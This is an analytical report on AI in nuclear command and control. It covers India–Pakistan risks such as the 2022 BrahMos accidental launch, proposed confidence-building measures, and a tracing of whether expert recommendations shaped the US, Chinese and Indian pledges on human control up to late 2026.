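Kritika Roy, of the Institute for Defence Studies and Analyses in New Delhi, expected India to adopt military AI slowly because its procurement is so risk-averse. She wrote that putting machine learning into the most critical systems would take many years and probably "another revolution in AI". She thought autonomous offensive weapons might frighten an opponent into striking first, but that an autonomous system could be "a positive force" in missile defence, where the response has to be immediate. She worried about unpredictability, citing the stock market crash of 6 May 2010, when trading programs reacted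 to one another in ways nobody had foreseen.

Sial was less reassured by Indian missile defence. She argued that India was moving towards pre-emptive strikes on Pakistan's nuclear forces, and listed its missile defences alongside longer-range cruise missiles, better surveillance and an anti-satellite weapon. In this view, India could destroy most of Pakistan's missiles on the ground and intercept the few that survived. AI would make the plan more credible by helping India find targets. Pakistan relies on hiding and moving its missiles, and Sial expected it to respond with stronger defences or more mobile launchers.

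This disagreement is hard to settle by negotiation because Roy and Sial can both describe the same equipment correctly. Indian officials cite their no-first-use pledge as proof that India plans no such attack. Topychkanov, a Russian specialist then at SIPRI, reported that many experts doubted India would strictly keep the pledge, partly because it lacked a secure force at sea. India's newer submarines weaken that reason but don't reassure Pakistani planners who worry about Indian cruise missiles and surveillance. Sial herself cautions that each side may respond to what it believes about the other's AI, which secrecy makes easy to exaggerate.

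The two countries' experts agreed more about who should decide on a launch. Sial thought Pakistan was unlikely to let AI decide, despite the shorter reaction times, and wrote that humans should never give up control. She also quoted a description of Pakistan's command centre as having a "fully automated" support system. The system she described keeps leaders informed about where the weapons are and does not fire them.

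### Official statements on human control

India made its clearest commitment on 24 February 2026, when Foreign Secretary Vikram Misri told the Conference on Disarmament that "the decision to use nuclear weapons would be taken by humans" (quoted in *Human Control and India’s Nuclear Doctrine in Age of AI*, Ballawar, 2026). According to The Tribune's *Preserving strategic stability remains vital* (2026), he repeated India's no-first-use policy in the same speech and said the country had a framework for judging whether military AI was reliable, safe and transparent.

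This was a real change. Saalman's survey, which SIPRI published the same month, reported a "concerted refusal" among Indian envoys to discuss AI and nuclear weapons together, although her interviews dated from 2018. Outside government, the retired Indian general Prakash Menon had already urged India to declare that AI would not launch its nuclear weapons autonomously, in a May 2023 article that Saalman cites. The AI she found in India's nuclear programme was mostly in manufacturing and management, including the production of Agni and Prithvi missiles. These are among the tasks that functional limits would normally permit.

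Like the sentence Biden and Xi agreed on, Misri's covers the decision but not the warning or advice behind it. India's no-first-use doctrine helps to fill that gap, because a government that waits to be attacked does not need software to speed up its decision. Ballawar, who formerly worked in the foreign ministry's policy planning division, argues that no first use depends on deliberate political decisions and that too much automation would undermine it.

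Pakistan's position is less explicit on nuclear weapons and stricter on other weapons. Unlike India, Pakistan endorsed the 2024 international document on military AI that calls for human control over nuclear use. In *AI Is Quietly Reshaping Nuclear Risk in South Asia*, a commentary for the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network, Khan (2026) finds that neither government has signalled support for autonomous nuclear decisions. She describes Pakistan as one of the more vocal advocates of a binding treaty on lethal autonomous weapons. India prefers flexible norms that would leave its technological options open.

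| | India | Pakistan |
|---|---|---|
| First use | Promises not to, but may answer a major chemical or biological attack with nuclear weapons | Makes no such promise |
| Main nuclear concern | China as well as Pakistan | India |
| Human control of nuclear use | Stated directly in February 2026 | Endorsed the 2024 international document |
| Autonomous weapons in general | Human judgement is essential, but no categorical ban | Binding rules that preserve meaningful human control |

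The difference over autonomous weapons affects which systems a framework would cover. In a UN paper of May 2025, which Saalman quotes, India defined full autonomy as "human out of loop" across the selection and attack of targets. It wanted any framework to exclude uncrewed vehicles and weapons already in use with a human in or on the loop. This would leave out many of the drones that worry Pakistan. It could also exempt an existing air-defence system that fires by itself while an officer watches.

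India and Pakistan both abstained when the UN General Assembly voted on AI in nuclear command in December 2025. Ballawar interprets India's abstention as an objection to rules that might unequally burden nuclear-armed states outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. This interpretation is sympathetic to India, but it fits the country's long record of demanding universal, non-discriminatory rules.

### The BrahMos launch of March 2022

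On 9 March 2022, India accidentally fired a BrahMos cruise missile into Pakistan. It carried no warhead and killed nobody. The times below are in Pakistan time, and much of the account of the flight comes from Pakistan's military.

| When | What India knew | What Pakistan knew |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March, about 6:43 pm | The crew knew that a missile had left its launcher during an inspection and that nobody had ordered an attack | Radar showed a fast object inside India, at first heading towards an Indian firing range |
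| The next few minutes | It is unclear how quickly senior leaders heard | The object turned towards Pakistan and crossed the border at high altitude; its payload and purpose were unknown |
| About 6:50 pm | The missile was beyond recall | It had come down near Mian Channu, in Punjab, and the wreckage could be examined |
| 10 March | The government said nothing in public | The military announced the intrusion and asked India to explain |
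| 11 and 12 March | On the evening of the 11th, the defence ministry blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance | On the 12th, the Foreign Office asked why India had not told Pakistan at once and called for a joint inquiry |
| August | The air force dismissed three officers for departing from procedure | The government still wanted a joint inquiry |

The most important fact, that the launch was a mistake, was available on the Indian side from the first minute. No improvement in Pakistani radar or software could have supplied it. A program trained on flight data might have correctly identified a BrahMos within seconds. But that identification could have been more alarming than "unknown object", because Sial had already named the BrahMos as one of the weapons India might use in a pre-emptive strike.

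AI could have helped with context by flagging that the missile was alone, that no Indian aircraft or troops were moving, and that its initial heading matched a test range. Officers could see much of this for themselves, and Pakistan did not retaliate. Stanislav Petrov reasoned similarly in 1983, when he doubted that a war would begin with only five missiles.

The danger would have been greater if a warning program had been connected to an automatic response. An automatic interceptor might have stopped the missile, though Pakistan said airliners nearby could have been hit. An automatic counter-strike would have launched a Pakistani attack within minutes because of an Indian maintenance error. Khan proposes "pause-and-verify" rules for automated air defences, under which a second source must confirm an ambiguous alert before the system engages more targets. Such a rule could let a battery fire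 at the incoming missile but prevent it from firing at other targets without confirmation.

On the Indian side, a simple interlock would probably have done more than AI. The air force later told a court in Delhi that the missiles' combat connectors had stayed attached to a junction box during the inspection. A switch that prevents firing while the connectors are attached would not need machine learning. Fail-safe reviews are meant to find this sort of fault, and the accident is a good reason for them to include conventional missiles that the other side might mistake for nuclear ones.

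### What experts drew from May 2025

Three years later, the same radar track would have looked like part of an offensive. Between 7 and 10 May 2025, after a massacre of tourists in Indian-administered Kashmir, India and Pakistan attacked each other with missiles, drones and aircraft. India fired BrahMos missiles at Pakistani air bases. If one of the missiles had been a stray, Pakistan would have found it difficult to believe an Indian message calling it an accident.

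Khan concludes from the fighting that India and Pakistan could already escalate quickly, and she thinks AI will "further shorten the fuse". She is particularly concerned about drones, because their launch sites may be hidden and armed groups may use drones too. Either country might blame the other's government for a strike by somebody else while automated defences were already responding. She also worries that a cyberattack on equipment near nuclear command could make leaders distrust their own warning data and act before they lost control.

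The armed forces seem to have drawn a different lesson. South Asian Voices, a publication on the region's security, reports that the Indian military responded to the conflict with an "AI roadmap" for bringing decision-support tools into operations within about a year. The data for such tools included the radio emissions, equipment locations and movement patterns of Pakistani army units. Pakistan's air force held an exercise centred on AI-enabled operations in February 2026. This does not show that India can find Pakistan's nuclear launchers, but a Pakistani officer with Sial's concerns would expect India to build an archive of army units' movements first.

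Indian Lieutenant General Vipul Shinghal told a summit in New Delhi that command authority must remain paramount however accurate AI becomes (Business Standard, *Command authority will remain paramount*, 2026). His remarks were about military decisions in general and did not address how much time a commander will have once both sides use tools built to speed up decisions.

Global Southasia's *Southasia remains the world's likeliest nuclear flashpoint* (2026) warns of growing "operational overconfidence" in the region. The four days of fighting ended without nuclear use, which can be read as proof that leaders know how to control escalation or as a narrow escape. Software would not determine which reading is right, and if planners gave a model the crisis as an example of successful control, its advice in the next crisis might be too bold.

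Even the nuclear signals are open to dispute. *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow* (Sood, 2026), a paper by a former Indian diplomat, examines how each country has perceived the other's manipulation of its arsenal, or the absence of any. An algorithm might detect that launchers have left a base, but the two sides have differed over whether such moves were made as a threat, for safety or on an exercise.

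### Proposals for the region and their prospects

India and Pakistan already have several agreements that could be extended. Topychkanov lists a 1988 promise not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, a 2005 agreement to give notice of missile tests, improvements to the military hotline that same year, and a 2007 agreement on nuclear weapon accidents. None has a verification mechanism. The 2005 agreement covers only tests of ballistic missiles, so it did not apply to the accidental launch of a BrahMos cruise missile in 2022. The 2007 agreement concerns nuclear weapons, so India could argue that it did not cover the BrahMos, which was unarmed.

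The most useful extension would be a duty to report immediately any missile or armed drone that crosses the border by mistake, whatever its warhead. Officers would need authority to send a short message before the government had finished its inquiry. When an Indian missile crossed into Pakistan by mistake in 2022, India took two days to acknowledge it. A message sent under this rule would probably still have arrived after the missile landed, but much sooner than that.

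The second column below judges each proposal by the BrahMos accident, and the third by what the two governments have recently said and done.

| Proposal | Use in March 2022 | Prospects |
|---|---|---|
| Both states affirm human control of nuclear launch (Khan) | None, as people never lost control of nuclear weapons | Good, especially as separate statements |
| Immediate notice of stray missiles, added to the 2007 agreement | High | Fair, because it protects both sides equally |
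| Cruise missiles added to the 2005 test-notice agreement | Low | Fair, though it would reveal more about testing |
| A special channel for drone incidents (Khan) | High if it also covered missiles | Fair |
| Pause-and-verify rules for air defences (Khan) | Useful if the defences had been automated | Good, since each military can adopt them alone, but hard to confirm |
| Informal restraint on cyberattacks near nuclear command (Khan) | None | Poor, because a victim could seldom prove a breach |
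| Risk-reduction centres linking India, Pakistan and China (Meegoda) | High | Poor while China and India avoid nuclear talks |
| Rules for naval encounters that cover autonomous vessels (Meegoda) | None | Fair, with a Soviet–American model to copy |
| Shared aerial monitoring (Topychkanov) | None | Poor, because Pakistan depends on hiding its missiles |

Meegoda wants such measures to be legally binding, arguing that India and Pakistan can avoid properly carrying out political promises. Khan would accept informal understandings, which require less trust. Khan's approach seems more realistic for now. India froze the two countries' broad dialogue after the Mumbai attacks of 2008, and relations between their diplomats have not improved. In October 2025, India's Ministry of External Affairs (2025) published a reply to Pakistan at the UN that called the Pakistani ambassador's statement "full of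 lies" and said Pakistan would be responsible for any nuclear escalation.

Broader proposals have fared worse. Since the 1990s, Pakistan has offered a "strategic restraint regime" covering nuclear restraint, missile competition and risk reduction. According to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, India has consistently dismissed it, citing China as the main threat. India would probably reject AI restrictions too if they were added to that package. A narrow agreement on accidents has a better chance because it would not limit the forces India wants against China. The exchange of nuclear facility lists under the 1988 agreement has continued through several crises, which suggests that both governments value limited, reciprocal routines.

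Experts could do preparatory work on restrictions, but they have mostly avoided the subject. Topychkanov found in 2020 that Chinese, Indian and Pakistani specialists had met in various Track II formats but avoided nuclear weapons and emerging technology. SIPRI held workshops on South Asian nuclear challenges in December 2020 and on confidence-building in May 2021 (SIPRI 2021). Another SIPRI study (2021) recommended flexible groups of two, three or more countries, drawn from India, Pakistan, China, Russia and the United States. A practical first exercise for Indian and Pakistani experts would be to replay the events of March 2022 twice, once in peacetime and once during fighting like that of May 2025, and write the message each side would have needed.

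China could also easily make the human-control pledge more useful to India. It affirmed the principle with the United States in 2024, but Saalman notes that China's November 2025 arms control paper referred only to human control over "relevant weapon systems". If China repeated the 2024 wording on nuclear weapons in its own statement, without addressing a particular rival, India would have less reason to treat a matching Pakistani statement as a bilateral concession, and the three countries would not have to sign anything together.

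## Tracing which recommendations governments adopted

In February 2026, India told the Conference on Disarmament that humans would decide on any use of its nuclear weapons, joining the United States, Britain, France and China in saying so publicly. The retired general Prakash Menon had urged New Delhi to make such a declaration almost three years earlier. He may have influenced the government, but so may the UN vote on the subject two months before the speech, or a wish to match China. Most claims that experts shaped official policy on AI and nuclear weapons are similarly uncertain.

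### Five questions about influence

A claim of influence is stronger the more of these questions have a favourable answer:

- Did the experts make their proposal before the government acted?
- Does the official text share details or unusual wording with the proposal?
- Is there a known route by which the proposal reached officials?
- Do the officials who made the decision credit the experts?
- Is there no other good explanation for what the government did?

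Similar wording can mislead because the basic principle is so obvious. Suppose an analyst starts by giving a 20 percent chance that an expert group influenced a pledge. If it did, the pledge would almost certainly say that humans must decide on nuclear use, perhaps 95 percent of the time. But officials working alone might well write the same thing, perhaps 80 percent of the time. Finding the principle in the text barely changes the estimate:

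(0.2 × 0.95) ÷ (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.8) ≈ 0.23

An unusual phrase is much better evidence. If it would appear in 30 percent of pledges that the group influenced and 1 percent of the others, the estimate rises to:

(0.2 × 0.3) ÷ (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.01) ≈ 0.88

These figures are invented, but they explain why a shared belief in human control proves so little.

The best-documented case of influence in this field began as a campaign about nuclear safety in general. The Nuclear Threat Initiative was already promoting fail-safe reviews when it worked with Congress on the mandate for the second American one. The evidence is strong because the proposal came first, the official text adopted its central idea, and the route between them is known. The precedent set by the first review, in the 1990s, is a partial rival explanation, but few claims of influence on AI policy have evidence this good.

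### American policy in 2021 and 2022

In its final report, published in March 2021, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence urged the United States to state publicly that only humans may authorise the use of nuclear weapons, to include that statement in the next Nuclear Posture Review, and to press Russia and China for similar commitments. The commission was an official advisory body created by Congress, not a Track II dialogue. Its vice chair, Robert Work, had been deputy secretary of defense.

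In its October 2022 posture review, the Pentagon promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to begin or end nuclear use. The commission had proposed this kind of statement and named the document that should contain it, and it had a legal duty to report to the president and Congress. The review did not credit the commission, but the commission seems likely to have influenced it.

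That influence probably affected the government's publications more than its actions. Three months before the review appeared, the United States, Britain and France had described human control as long-standing policy in their paper for the Non-Proliferation Treaty conference, using almost the same formula about "informing and executing" a decision. The commission had advised only on who authorises nuclear use, so officials apparently went further than it had asked.

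Hruby and Miller had also proposed a declaration on human authorisation, in August 2021. Their paper could have reached government through Hruby's post at the Energy Department. But the paper came out five months after the commission's report, and its other two proposals, on autonomous weapons and non-nuclear options, do not appear in the 2022 statements. There is little reason to think it had an effect independent of the commission's report.

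### The nuclear clause that disappeared and returned

The next official text was a declaration on military AI, which the State Department issued in February 2023 at a conference in The Hague. Its nuclear clause, one of twelve proposals, was quoted in the Washington Examiner. It repeated the American, British and French formula from the previous year and asked all states to follow it. At the same conference, more than 50 states, including China, endorsed a separate and more general promise that humans would remain responsible for decisions made with military AI.

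The revised declaration that the State Department opened for other governments to join in November 2023 no longer included the nuclear clause. SIPRI's researchers noted that Washington wanted wider support and that some governments without nuclear weapons feared the principle would make nuclear use look legitimate. Fifty-four other countries now back the declaration. Experts had been asking for more commitments on nuclear AI, so other governments' objections explain the removal better than expert advice does.

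The clause appeared again in September 2024, in the *Blueprint for Action* from a summit on military AI in Seoul. The document called for human control and involvement in the same actions "critical to informing and executing" nuclear decisions. It added that this was without prejudice to the ultimate goal of a world free of nuclear weapons, which addressed the objection about legitimacy. About 60 countries endorsed the document, including Pakistan but not China.

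Two months later, in his meeting with Biden, Xi accepted a shorter sentence that covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. China may have found the reference to "informing" a decision too broad. It may also have objected to unrelated parts of the Seoul document, which covered much more than nuclear weapons. Either way, the Biden-Xi sentence, which Brookings and Tsinghua later linked to their dialogue, omits the unusual phrase found in the earlier texts.

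### Whether Brookings and Tsinghua prepared the Biden–Xi statement

The dialogue's members have made claims of quite different strength about its influence. At the Brookings webinar in January 2025, Kahl said that the two teams had agreed on human control of nuclear launch decisions and that he was proud to say the presidents had "endorsed this principle". He implied a connection but did not say that the dialogue caused the endorsement. Brookings later used the phrase "laying the groundwork" in the title of an article about the project.

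Andrew Forrest, whose foundation helped pay for the dialogue, made a much stronger claim, telling the webinar that progress on human control "came from the publication of a common glossary". The timing is consistent with this, since the glossaries came out in August 2024, three months before the presidents met, but the wording of the presidents' sentence does not support it. The sentence uses neither team's definition of human control and does not mention AI.

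The teams had reached their agreement by the spring of 2024, before the presidents' statement, so the dialogue could have laid groundwork for it. But the American commission had already recommended in 2021 that the United States seek a Chinese commitment, and human control had been published American policy since 2022. The dialogue may have discussed the idea before 2021, because its early scenarios included AI and nuclear use. Outsiders cannot check this, since the teams published nothing for several years.

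Several people could have carried the idea between the dialogue and the two governments. On the American side, it may have passed mostly from the government to the dialogue. Kahl's office led the work on the 2022 posture review while he was under secretary for policy, and he took over the American team after leaving the Pentagon. He could have brought an existing government position into the talks.

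If the dialogue made a difference, it was more likely in Beijing, where the government had not yet made the commitment. The former vice foreign minister who chaired Tsinghua's centre, or the retired officers on its team, could have told officials that the Americans were serious about the proposal and that it would not require China to reveal anything about its forces. Xiao told the webinar that scholars should "go ahead" on subjects the governments were not ready to discuss directly. However, none of the speakers said they had briefed an official or that one had asked for the teams' conclusions.

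Chinese accounts don't credit the dialogue either. Sun (2026), in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, describes the first official AI talks, held in Geneva in May 2024, and the presidents' agreement that November. He does not attribute the agreement to the dialogue, though he belongs to the Tsinghua centre and would have good reason to mention its contribution. He writes that Track II talks can build an expert consensus that may "eventually support official talks".

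There is also a strong rival explanation, which is that American officials were asking Beijing for the commitment directly. On 2 May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, publicly urged China and Russia to match the American, British and French pledge. The Geneva talks followed within two weeks. *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, says that Xi agreed after "a year of grinding diplomacy".

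That description also gives some reason to doubt the argument that the pledge was empty, since a year of hard negotiation seems excessive for renouncing something neither president would consider. But Beijing may have objected to accepting an American formula, or wanted something in return, even if it had no intention of automating a launch.

Official pressure and expert preparation could both have helped bring about the pledge. But the Americans would almost certainly have sought it without the dialogue, because their own commission had recommended it and their diplomats were publicly requesting it. The dialogue probably did not originate the commitment, though it may have made it somewhat easier for Beijing to accept. "Groundwork" is a fair word for that possible contribution, which remains unproven.

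An account from either negotiating team could change this assessment. Dumbacher worked on the commitment inside the US government after taking part in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's talks with Russian experts. Her career suggests that ideas may reach government more effectively through people than through reports, but people's influence is harder to trace.

### The UN resolution and the treaty conference

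The UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in nuclear command in December 2025. It asked nuclear-armed states to keep these systems under human control and to say so in their published policies. More than 110 states voted in favour. Fewer than ten, including the United States and Russia, voted against, and more than 40, including India and Pakistan, abstained.

The large majority shows that interest in the issue had spread well beyond the few governments and institutes that first worked on it, but most of those votes came from states with no nuclear command systems to restrict. The United States had already published a policy of human control, so its vote suggests that at least some nuclear-armed states are more willing to declare their own limits than to accept limits set by the General Assembly. Experts who want a UN text may therefore need to choose between a large majority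 and the agreement of nuclear-armed states.

Saltini and participants in the Geneva roundtables had wanted members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty to discuss AI at the treaty's 2026 review conference. The conference ended in May without an agreed outcome document, so the members adopted no joint position on the subject. This is weak evidence about the merits of the proposals, because the 2015 and 2022 conferences also failed to agree on a final document, over disputes unrelated to AI.

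### CNAS's advice and the May summit

CNAS published its advice on 4 May 2026, shortly before Trump travelled to Beijing. Jacob Stokes and Daniel Remler wrote that China had raised AI as a general area for cooperation when Trump and Xi met in South Korea the previous October, but that the two leaders had not discussed it in depth and no talks had followed. They made three main recommendations:

- Trump and Xi should reaffirm human control over nuclear weapons;
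- experts from both governments should work out what this means for AI in nuclear operations;
- the talks should also cover conventional weapons.

For conventional weapons, they were thinking of cases such as an AI system launching a cyberattack on the wrong target, or autonomous drone ships colliding. Discussing such cases in advance could help each side tell an accident from an attack. They also suggested that the presidents order their armed forces to work out the details in newly revived military talks.

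Stokes and Remler expected critics to say that an agreement would constrain the United States more than China, and they acknowledged China's poor record on a 2015 cybersecurity deal. They replied that Washington already has a policy on military AI and would mainly be explaining it. This reply is convincing for a renewed pledge, which would require nothing new of the United States, but less so for expert talks on nuclear operations, where American officials would have to decide how much to reveal about their own systems.

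On 19 May, a foreign ministry spokesperson said the two leaders had agreed at the summit to hold an official dialogue on AI, according to *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) from Xinhua, China's state news agency. He did not mention nuclear weapons or the armed forces. For *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, DigiChina, a Stanford project, asked specialists to assess the summit's results. The introduction refers to the "uncertain promise" of the new channels.

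The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), which reports on the summit, says that the two countries should build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". This should not count as a commitment on nuclear forces, because the two governments use the phrase for their relationship as a whole, including trade. Among nuclear specialists, strategic stability means that neither side has a strong reason to strike first or to race for more weapons.

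CNAS published its advice before the summit, but noted that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already suggested AI might be on the agenda. The leaders agreed on a general dialogue, which was much closer to what China had raised in South Korea than to CNAS's proposal for talks on nuclear operations. There is no good evidence that the article affected the outcome.

### The September dialogue and incident channel

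The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) reported in July that the planned talks would be the first official US–China dialogue on AI under Trump. They took place just before Xi's visit to Washington. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) placed them within consultations on economic and trade issues. Treasury Secretary Bessent led much of the American preparation. He could reach the president easily, but his department does not run nuclear forces, which may help explain why the results concerned AI in general.

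Xi visited from 23 to 25 September. The two governments agreed to establish a communication channel for AI incidents and a regular AI dialogue, with the next exchange due by November. Their texts are almost identical except for the name of the technology. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American version, which uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", throughout. The White House said both sides had agreed to use that term, but the Chinese version uses "AI".

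The difference could matter because "super intelligence" usually means a system far more capable than people, and under that definition a channel for "SI incidents" would not cover a crude drone or a faulty warning program. The White House clearly intends the term to mean all AI, and officials can clarify this in one sentence. Still, the two governments began their dialogue with different names for its subject, even though the Brookings and Tsinghua teams had already spent years comparing definitions.

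Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the official Chinese list of results, which mentions nuclear weapons only in a point about Iran. After the eight points, the list adds that the two countries' armed forces will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. That memorandum may do more to reduce nuclear risk than the AI channel, because it would connect officers who might have to explain a missile or an aircraft. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

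Experts had proposed an incident channel well before September. The Geneva roundtable of December 2024 suggested a quick way to communicate when an AI system malfunctions, SIPRI recommended hotlines in October 2025, and Qi described a narrow channel for exchanging facts in June 2026. Jiang's proposal for a military hotline was probably not the source, because it appeared so close to the summit. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that Bessent had focused on the channel when he met Chinese officials the weekend before.

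The wording suggests that the channel did not come from the nuclear proposals. Neither government limited it to military incidents, and Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to report. Public concern about advanced AI had also risen sharply that month. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) describes a precautionary slowdown at Anthropic and a call from OpenAI, in the same week as the summit, for governments to set up secure channels for sharing security concerns. Public concern probably explains the channel's timing better than the nuclear literature does, although experts had helped make the idea familiar.

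The discussion afterwards also concentrated on civilian AI. At a Brookings event on 6 October, experts hoped the next official meeting would establish a regular dialogue and a way to discuss cross-border incidents. Kyle Chan of Brookings proposed starting with limited information, some of it already public. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggested technical exchanges on testing AI systems. Asked whether arms control was a suitable model for now, the former negotiator James Andrew Lewis replied, "The short answer is no" (China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026)). Lewis thought governments lacked the data to negotiate arms control and would do better to discuss standards and principles. His objection is reasonable for AI as a whole, but a pledge on nuclear launch needs much less data and already exists.

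By 11 November the channel was still being set up. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes Bessent as saying the two countries had begun their dialogue and were "establishing" a direct line for serious incidents.

### What the leaders said in Shenzhen

The South China Morning Post had reported that China, Russia and the United States were discussing limits on AI in their nuclear arsenals. If so, they did not finish in time for the summit on 19 November. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) contains four points and does not mention AI.

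In the nuclear point, the leaders repeat that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", which all five powers had endorsed in January 2022, and promise a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. Renshaw and Hunnicutt note that China has long resisted formal nuclear talks because its arsenal is much smaller than the other two. Its agreement to any three-way dialogue is therefore a modest advance, and AI could be a relatively easy subject to include. But the leaders gave no timetable, and Putin told reporters that nobody would be forced to comply with their decisions.

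Trump and Xi also met separately. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi said the two countries should work together to guard against AI's risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". This is broader than the 2024 sentence, but the readout presents it as Xi's own view, not a joint agreement. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) reports that Trump warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation.

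Bessent described a more specific understanding the next day. According to the Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, he told CNBC that the presidents had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and added that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". That would cover a nuclear launch, which is plainly a major military action, but Bessent did not mention nuclear weapons in the remarks Reuters quoted. He also left unclear whether smaller attacks could be autonomous.

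An interview with one minister carries less authority than a readout, and much less than a joint text. The Chinese readout is consistent with Bessent's account, since Xi did speak of human control, but it does not confirm a military agreement.

The published accounts of 2026 treat AI and nuclear weapons separately.

| Account | What it says about AI | What it says about nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
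| Chinese foreign ministry, 19 May | The governments will hold a dialogue | Nothing |
| White House passage on AI, 25 September | A "super intelligence" dialogue and incident channel | Nothing |
| Chinese list of results, 26 September | An AI dialogue and incident channel | Iran should not develop them |
| Chinese readout of Trump and Xi's meeting, 19 November | Xi wants AI always under human control | Nothing |
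| Three-leader declaration, 19 November | Nothing | Nuclear war must never be fought; the three will hold talks on risk |
| Bessent's interview, 20 November | Humans should be involved in military decisions | Nothing in the quoted remarks |

None of these texts cancels the 2024 commitment, and Sun called it a "solid foundation" in May 2026. But Trump and Xi have not repeated it in any of them, though doing so was the simplest of CNAS's requests. The presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could put the nuclear commitment and Bessent's broader understanding in writing.

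### Adopted, partly adopted and ignored

The comparison below records what governments had publicly done by early December 2026. "Ignored" means no nuclear-armed government is publicly known to have acted on the proposal. "Adopted" means the official action matches the proposal, whether or not the experts caused it.

| Proposal | Official action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The United States publicly affirms human control of nuclear use (the 2021 commission; Hruby and Miller) | Posture review and joint statement with Britain and France, 2022 | Adopted |
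| China makes a similar commitment (the 2021 commission) | Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | Adopted |
| All five treaty powers make a joint declaration (the Normandy experts) | Four have made commitments, but Russia has not joined them | Partly adopted |
| Human control also covers the information behind a decision (the Normandy briefing) | Already in the American, British and French statement; repeated in Seoul in 2024, but absent from the US–China text | Partly adopted |
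| US law requires human control over lethal force (Chaudhry and Klein) | The 2025 defence act calls for a human in the loop, but only for nuclear decisions | Partly adopted |
| Nuclear-armed states carry out fail-safe reviews (Nuclear Threat Initiative) | The United States finished one in 2024; no other state is known to have held a comparable review | Partly adopted |
| A channel for AI incidents (SIPRI; Qi; Jiang) | Agreed in September 2026 without a specific military role; still being set up in November | Partly adopted |
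| US–China talks cover AI in conventional weapons (CNAS) | An understanding on military decisions, by Bessent's account | Partly adopted, if China confirms it |
| Official experts discuss AI in nuclear operations (CNAS) | The new AI dialogue has no announced nuclear agenda | Ignored |
| A shared definition of meaningful human control (Jiang) | None | Ignored |
| No use of AI to interfere with a rival's nuclear command (Kahl) | None | Ignored |
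| A moratorium on high-risk models in nuclear command (Saltini) | None | Ignored |
| A maximum probability of accidental launch (Saltini and Pan) | None | Ignored |
| No AI anywhere in nuclear command (IPPNW) | None; US Strategic Command calls AI integral to its mission | Ignored |
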